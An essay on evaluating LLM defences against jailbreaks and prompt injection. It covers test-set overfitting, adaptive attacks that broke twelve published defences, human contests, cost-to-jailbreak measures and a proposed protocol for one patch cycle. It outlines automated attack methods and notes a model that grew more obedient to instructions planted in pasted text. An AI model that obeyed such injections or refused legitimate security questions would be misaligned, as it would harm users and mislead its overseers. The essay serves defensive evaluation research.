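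The first replay also tends to look like progress even if nobody has patched anything. Suppose a red team tries 1,000 attacks once each, each with a 10% chance of working. About 100 succeed and go into the suite. When the developer replays those 100 on the unchanged model, only about ten will work. The suite's success rate appears to fall from 100% to 10%, but only because the team selected attacks that happened to work the first time. To avoid this, the developer can run each stored attack several more times on the old version and use only those extra runs as the baseline.

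### How a test set wears out

The most obvious way to make a test less informative is to train the defender on the attacks it failed on. If a defender fails on 40 of 200 attacks and the developer trains it on those 40, a second run with no failures shows that the training worked on those attacks. It is little evidence of how the defender would handle 200 new ones.

A test also becomes less reliable, even if nobody trains on it, when the developer uses its scores to choose between versions. Suppose a developer tests 100 candidate patches on the same 200 attacks, and each patch has a true failure rate of 20%. If the errors are independent, the best candidate will appear to let through only about 13% of attacks, purely by luck. The bias grows when each new candidate builds on the scores of earlier ones, because the developer can gradually fit the quirks of the test set without ever looking at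 an attack.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed a remedy in *The reusable holdout* (2015). In one of their simulations, the labels were coin flips, so no classifier could truly do better than 50%. An analyst who kept consulting the same held-out data still ended up with a classifier that seemed to score above 60% on them. Their solution puts a gatekeeper between the analyst and the data. For red-teaming, it would work like this:

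1. Split a collection of attacks at random into a working set, which the developer may study, and a hidden set.
2. For each new version of the defender, the gatekeeper measures the success rate on both sets.
3. If the rates are close, the gatekeeper reports only the working set's rate, which the developer already knows.
4. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, the gatekeeper reports the hidden set's rate with some noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget of such answers.

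The developer learns about the hidden set mainly when a version has overfitted the working set. The required size of the hidden set therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of versions tested, and roughly with the square root of the number of corrections.

Blum and Hardt designed *The Ladder* (2015) for public leaderboards. It publishes a new score only if an entry beats the previous best by more than a set step, and it rounds that score to the nearest multiple of the step. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With a step of five percentage points, a developer whose defender starts at a 100% failure rate can get at most 20 new scores from the test, however many versions they submit.

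The Ladder's guarantee covers the best score so far, with an error of order (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n test cases. For 100 submissions and 1,000 attacks, that is about 23 percentage points, ignoring constant factors, so the guarantee is weak at the usual size of a red-team test, though the method may do much better in practice. The Ladder also gives a release that is worse than its predecessor the predecessor's score, so the developer wouldn't find out that protection had slipped. A benchmark would need a separate alarm for such drops, and every alarm would reveal something about the hidden attacks.

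Both methods require the developer to work without seeing the hidden attacks that succeeded, though it needs those attacks to write a patch. They also assume that the test cases are random draws from one unchanging source, but next month's attackers may use techniques that no hidden attack contains. If the defender runs on the developer's servers, every hidden prompt passes through them, so secrecy depends on the developer's promise not to look.

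### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

A fixed set of attacks can give misleading results even when it is new. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Their automated attackers proposed attacks, scored the results, and used the most promising ones to write the next batch. One version trained a language model by reinforcement learning, and another had a language model mutate the best attacks so far. They also held a contest with more than 500 human participants.

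For each defence, they chose the method that seemed most likely to work, and they didn't try to save computing power. They checked the successes by hand, since attacks can fool automated judges as well as defenders.

| Defence | Approach | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark trusted text or repeat the user's request | Over 95% |
| RPO | Add an optimised safety instruction | 98% |
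| Circuit Breakers, StruQ | Train the model on known attacks | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Train the model on known attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter the text | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter the text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Check whether the text makes a model forget a secret | Every case |
| MELON | Run the agent twice and compare its actions | 76% |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two defences in the first row, and 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign. Nasr and colleagues also found that the attacker's success rate against MELON rose from 76% to 95% when the attacker knew how the defence worked.

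These numbers are strong evidence that the original tests were too easy. They can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's own test procedure and picked a different attack for each. They also don't measure how much effort an attacker needs. Nasr and colleagues recommend keeping filters, because a filter that fails against a determined attacker may still stop many careless ones.

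On a subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants, taken together, succeeded every time. This compares one program with a group of people, and the ranking is also out of date because GPT-Red later outperformed human red-teamers.

### Attackers kept out of training

Defenders have responded partly by training against attackers that learn. According to Nasr and colleagues, only this kind of training had produced meaningful robustness in image recognition. In CoDeL's evaluation, adaptive attacks broke Meta-SecAlign less than a fifth of the time, and CoDeL's own defender resisted them better. But Nasr and colleagues broke Meta-SecAlign 96% of the time. The test conditions differ, so attacker strength doesn't explain the whole gap, but the gap suggests that the attackers in CoDeL's evaluation were fairly weak. That evaluation therefore doesn't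 show how CoDeL's defender would do against the stronger search Nasr and colleagues used.

A more convincing test uses an attacker that the defender never trained against. This shows whether the defender has learned something general or only how to counter the attacker it trained with. CoER's defender, for example, did far worse against GPT-5.4's attacks than against those from its own training. The drawback is that the developer either can't train on some of its best attacks or has to build a second attacker only for testing.

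Withholding fails if the two attackers are too similar, for example because both started from the same language model and learned to pursue the same goals. It also fails if both attack through the same channel. Damianakis and Psounis report an example from one of Anthropic's system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests at release. Anthropic trained a model to recognise injections in the results of its tools. Early versions then became more likely to obey instructions planted in text a user had pasted. A withheld attacker that used only tool results would not have revealed this.

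The same system card warns that "Fixed datasets of known attacks can provide a false sense of security". Anthropic and Google now both test with adaptive attackers, which is probably the clearest change in developers' practice since the twelve defences were broken.

### Success by number of attempts

An adaptive attacker usually gets more than one try, and a single success rate can hide how much the attacker gains from further attempts. For example, two systems might each fail on 5% of attempts. In the first, every goal has a 5% chance of success on each attempt. In the second, attacks always succeed on five goals out of 100 and never on the rest. With one attempt per goal, the systems look identical. After 100 attempts per goal, the attacker has reached about 99 goals in the first system and still only five in the second.

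Plotting the share of goals reached against the number of attempts distinguishes the two. It also avoids picking a single number of attempts at which every result looks the same. At Tava's last checkpoint, all three trained attackers broke the original defender on every request within eight tries, so success within eight tries could no longer distinguish them, but their first attempts succeeded at different rates (73%, 58% and 81%). Against a very robust defender, first attempts nearly always fail, and differences appear only after many tries.

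In recent results, developers often state the number of attempts. Google's results for Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, are for 150 attempts per scenario. Readers need that number to compare these results with those from a test that allowed ten attempts or a thousand.

Measuring a full curve takes little more work than measuring its last point, because a record of 100 attempts per goal also shows the results after one, ten or 50. But what counts as an attempt varies, from a single message in one contest to a complete task with many steps in an agent test. Damianakis and Psounis found that, with training time included, an attempt took 0.6 seconds on a graphics processor for their own attacker and between 2.9 and 14.5 seconds for its rivals, so they compared attackers using equal amounts of compute. A curve also describes only the attacker that produced it, and it may keep rising after the last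 recorded attempt.

### Hours and dollars to the first break

For human attackers, working time is a more natural unit than attempts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that of two models released six months apart, the more robust one took experts about 40 times as long to jailbreak for biological misuse. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's tests, Davies gives times of ten minutes and seven hours. The institute found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested.

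Time to first break measures the effort an attack takes, which is what a developer most wants to raise. But a single break is a very noisy measurement. If the experts had the same chance of success in every hour of work, and the institute had timed one break on each model, the true ratio of the times could lie anywhere from about 1.1 to 1,600, at 95% confidence. Ten independent breaks on each model would make the ratio accurate to within a factor of about 2.5, but few organisations have enough experts for that.

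The experts also change. They may bring tricks they learned on the first model to the second, which makes the second look weaker than it is. Averaging only the searches that found a break has the same effect, so an evaluator should report the others as "more than 20 hours", or whatever the limit was.

The choice of harm can matter as much as the choice of model. Davies reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm, a factor of 30. The 40-fold improvement therefore measures progress on the harms the developer had worked hardest to prevent. Davies also found that a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks, so developers can't assume that more capable models will be safer.

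Measuring an attack's cost in dollars makes human time and computing power comparable. The research organisation FAR.AI tested four models to find what it would cost to jailbreak each one reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300. The attackers in this test failed to break Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, though other attackers might succeed. Jailbreaking also gets cheaper as computing prices fall and people publish their attacks, so a system can become less secure by this measure without changing.

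### Gray Swan's contests and tracker

Contests involve more attackers than any developer employs. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 19 contests since September 2024, with 147 models and 8.5 million conversations. In the contest of 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of them broke a model. That rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

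All the models in a contest face the same crowd in the same weeks, so large differences between their break rates are informative. The average rate, 2.8% of messages, is less informative because it also depends on who takes part. Only 1,179 participants broke anything, and they averaged about 133 breaks each. If every message had a 2.8% chance of success, almost anyone who sent 200 messages would have broken a model. Many participants may have given up early, but a minority of skilled people probably produced most of the breaks, perhaps often by reusing an attack that worked. If a few hundred of them had stayed away, the rate would have fallen without any model becoming safer.

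This makes it difficult to measure progress from one contest to the next. Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that in the first contest, in 2024, participants usually broke even the best-protected models within about a day. The tasks have since become harder and fewer people can do them, so a lower break rate could reflect weaker attackers as well as stronger models. A more stable result is that every model fails at least once, as happened in a prompt injection contest that Gray Swan's *Latest News* reported in March 2026, where 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models.

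For the tracker, which measures something different from the contests, Gray Swan runs its own benchmarks on each new model and publishes every result. On its test of safeguards against chemical misuse, single attempts succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan has run this test on 54 models, so the results come close to one long row of the cross-table. It keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data.

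The contests supply the attacks, which keeps the benchmarks closer to what people really try. But an attack found on last year's model is fixed when it is used on this year's, so it has the same bias as a replayed one. Gray Swan can correct for this by adding new attacks, as it presumably did for version 2.0 of its prompt injection benchmark, but then scores from different versions can't be compared directly. Running a few models on both versions would link the scores.

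### Safety and usefulness together

A defender can improve all of these measures by refusing more requests. The Amazon contest addressed this by steeply penalizing lost usefulness. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) recommends scoring the user's request separately from the model's response, so that harmful answers to malicious requests and refusals of legitimate ones count as different kinds of failure.

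They also tested models on 1,849 prompts that asked for help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model gave a forbidden answer 44% of the time, every closed frontier model did so less than 16% of the time, and the two best stayed below 1%. A model could score below 1% by using good judgement or by refusing most questions about security, and the only way to distinguish the two is to test it on legitimate requests. Most people who ask a model for help with security are defenders, so refusing most of their questions would be a serious fault.

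Measuring how often a defender refuses harmless requests doesn't require an attacker, but a small sample can miss a real increase. Tava tested the trained defenders on 56 harmless prompts and found at most two additional refusals. Even if there had been no new refusals, the true increase could have been as high as five percentage points. The harmless requests also need to resemble the attacks in topic and style, because a defender that has started refusing harmless chemistry questions will still answer unrelated requests, such as one for a birthday poem.

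### A protocol for one patch cycle

A developer could combine these measures in each cycle. The following plan allows 1,000 attack attempts.

| | Attempts | Version attacked | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old attacks | 200 | New | Find repaired flaws that have reopened |
| Current attacker | 200 | New | Check the patch against the attacker that prompted it |
| Unseen attacker | 600 | Old and new, 300 each | Check whether the improvement is general |

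1. Before writing the patch, the developer stores the old version with all its filters and settings, and writes down what counts as a success and which results would stop the release.
2. The developer builds the patch from the current attacker's findings. A separate team keeps the unseen attacker to itself.
3. The red team replays 40 old attacks on the new version, five times each.
4. The current attacker searches afresh for weaknesses in the new version, and doesn't just repeat its earlier attacks.
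5. The unseen attacker pursues the same 30 goals on both versions, with ten attempts per goal on each.
6. Both versions answer the same 2,000 harmless requests, many of them on sensitive topics.
7. One judge scores all the answers in random order, without knowing which version wrote them. People check every success and a sample of the failures.
8. After the release decision, the unseen attacker's findings go to the developer. It becomes the current attacker for the next cycle, and somebody has to supply a new one.

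If the current attacker also made 200 attempts on the old version, the comparison can detect a fall in its success rate from 20% to 10%. Testing the unseen attacker on 30 goals can detect only large changes, such as a fall from 60% of goals reached to 25%. Five replays of an old attack will almost certainly catch it if it now works half the time, but more often than not will miss it if it works 10% of the time. Because both versions answer the same harmless requests, the developer can look only at the requests where the two versions differ. If the new version refuses 20 that the old one answered, and answers five that the old one refused, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

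The combination of results matters more than any single one. If only the current attacker does worse, the defender has probably just adapted to that attacker's habits. If the unseen attacker does worse too and refusals haven't risen, the defence has probably improved more generally. The unseen attacker is also tested against the old version to check that it isn't simply weak. If it fails against both versions, it may be, and the developer has learned very little.

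One objection is that the plan needs a new attacker every cycle, which few developers can afford. They could instead use the same attacker for several releases, keep it hidden from the people who write the patches, and tell them only whether each version passed, much as the Ladder does. The test would still become less informative with reuse, but more slowly.

A more serious objection is that the separate team may find a dangerous flaw and keep it from the people who could fix it. If a flaw could do real damage, the team should report it immediately and give up that part of the test. This makes the measurement worse, but leaving users exposed to keep a clean comparison would be hard to defend.

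The budget is also too small to rank attack families reliably, and it provides almost no information about rare failures. Even if all 300 of the unseen attacker's attempts on the new version failed, the true success rate could be as high as 1%, assuming independent attempts. At that rate, a product that faces a million attacks would see 10,000 successes. An automated attacker could make many times more attempts, and the same shares would still be a reasonable starting point. Estimating how many techniques remain undiscovered would require setting aside another share of the budget for an attacker that doesn't learn.

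Finally, the whole plan may take too long for an urgent patch. A developer who has to block an attack that outsiders are already using can run the old attacks and the harmless requests in a few hours, release the filter, and let the unseen attacker test it afterwards.
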